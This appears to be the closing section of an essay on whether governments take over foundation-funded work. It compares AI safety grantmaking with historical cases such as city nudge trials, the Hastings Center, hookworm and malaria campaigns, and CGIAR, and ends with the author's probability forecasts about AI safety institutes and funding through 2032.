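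The strength of the evidence hardly affected whether cities adopted a nudge. Collins's *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* reports that they adopted 25 percent of the nudges that appeared to backfire, 25 percent of those with a positive but statistically insignificant result, and 30 percent of those that clearly worked. Cities adopted 38 percent of the nudges in the top third by effect size and 17 percent of those in the bottom third, but that difference could be chance.

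Cities were more likely to adopt a tested change if it was to a message they already sent than if the message was new. The cost of sending new letters doesn't seem to explain this, because an earlier version of the study (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. That points to inertia, where officials who already send an email every year keep sending the improved one. Experts and practitioners had predicted that evidence would matter more than it did.

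The 27 percent figure should not be used in a forecast about AI. A city risks nothing by ignoring a better parking letter, whereas a government would have more reason to act on the threat of an AI disaster. On the other hand, these cities had volunteered for the trials, which should make adoption easier than when a foundation approaches a ministry uninvited. The figure is useful for showing how much the fifth premise can reduce a grant's expected benefit. In Open Philanthropy's example, the risky grant prevented 500 deaths on average. If its benefits also depended on a government adopting the result, and governments did so 27 percent of the time, the average would fall to 135, and the safe grant would be nearly four times as good.

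People who try to scale up charitable programs report the same difficulty. Water For People's *The government perspective on what nonprofits and funders can do differently* (2026) finds that even nonprofits with strong evidence and long partnerships with governments often struggle to get beyond pilots or partial adoption. Giving Compass' *Advancing Social Impact After a Pilot Program* says the usual approach of running a pilot and then lobbying with the data has a "generally low" success rate.

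Muehlhauser's review of young fields is slightly better evidence than the casebook because it includes two fields that stayed small. Advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. The hostility that followed may have stunted both fields. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled AI safety and had good sources, so we can't use them to estimate a success rate either. They do show that a field can attract devoted supporters and still fail to win over the institutions around it.

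### Replies from the optimists

An optimist can point out that Britain and the United States opened their institutes in 2023, eight years after Open Philanthropy's first grants, a shorter interval than any in the table above. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, attributes most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, "arguably" including the network of state institutes, to dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. He has an interest in that account, but the new institutes did need staff who understood the subject, and foundations had paid to train some of them.

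The pessimist is right that a government can open an institute without taking over the field, but this may not matter. A donor who cares more about the risk than about its own spending should welcome new public institutes, even if no government ever takes over any of its grants.

The incidents of 2026 give governments the motive they used to lack. The attack on Hugging Face gave officials a reason to worry that did not depend on theory. The nearest parallel is the *gambiae* epidemic of 1938. But the earlier outbreak in Natal shows how quickly such a motive can fade, since only the visible part of the problem was funded out of fear.

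The history of bioethics suggests a more durable benefit. The Rockefeller Foundation was among the first funders of the Hastings Center, founded in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute two years later. American medical schools barely taught the subject at the time. Then scandals over medical experiments, along with new technologies such as heart transplants, led government commissions and courts to look for experts. Muehlhauser concludes that bioethicists had done enough work by then to be accepted as those experts, and so had a lasting influence on early laws and court decisions. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 percent required one.

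The donors paid for people who were ready when a crisis came, and public bodies borrowed their ideas without a government having to take over the Hastings Center. Muehlhauser thinks the funders "got lucky" in how much difference this made. For AI safety, this kind of influence is a more realistic hope than a signed transfer like Brazil's, and it is a reason to fund alignment theory that no minister would currently pay for.

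### Predictions

The predictions and probabilities below are the author's own. They are conditional on advanced AI not having transformed or destroyed the institutions involved before the deadline.

| Prediction | Confidence | The history behind it |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of 2030, more national governments will have a body that tests advanced AI models than a yearly grant program for alignment research | 90% | Governments paid sooner for results they could see |
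| At the end of 2030, none of Coefficient Giving's five largest AI safety grantees of 2026 will get more than half of its income from governments | 90% | Crop centers found public money after their donors reached a limit, and these donors haven't |
| By the end of 2028, the UK institute will have published results from at least one test that a foundation helped to create | 85% | Methods and people moved to the WHO without any contract |
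| Between 2027 and 2032, the yearly budget of the UK institute or of its American counterpart will fall at least once in cash terms | 80% | Natal in 1932, and American counties after 1930 |
| In 2028, Coefficient Giving will commit more to AI safety than those two institutes spend together | 75% | Foundations remained important funders long after governments arrived |
| By the end of 2031, at least five governments will be putting a combined $100 million a year or more into a shared fund for AI safety research | 15% | CGIAR's donors had successful crops to point to |
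| If such a fund exists, donors will earmark more than half of its money by its fifth year | 75% | The WHO and CGIAR both drifted this way |

The prediction about Coefficient Giving's spending in 2028 is the easiest to overturn, because a single law could change the funding, as the Social Security Act did for county health work. A serious AI accident in the United States could prompt such a law, and that possibility accounts for most of the 25 percent chance that the prediction is wrong.

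The second prediction is the better test of the argument from precedent. If a government takes over the funding of a large safety organization by 2030, the fifth premise is more plausible than the seven conditions suggest, and an incident will probably have been the reason. If the shared fund also appears, with few restrictions on its money, the comparison with the WHO and CGIAR was misleading.

Several things that donors would most like to know lie beyond the reach of this history:

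- *Whether alignment can be solved.* The foundation's record with known remedies, such as thymol for hookworm, is no guide to whether a remedy exists.
- *When very capable AI will arrive.* The answer decides which of the historical delays matter, and nothing in the history of wheat or malaria bears on it.
- *Whether there will be a second chance.* Brazil let *gambiae* escape in 1931 and beat it nine years later. Some AI failures might not allow another attempt.
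- *What companies will do.* No firm manufactured hookworm or profited from making it stronger. A government could make AI companies pay for safety research instead of paying for it itself, an option that the IHD never had with a parasite.
- *Whether governments will share what they learn.* Nobody had much reason to keep a rice variety secret. A state that learns how to control a powerful AI system, or how to break into one, may decide to tell no one.
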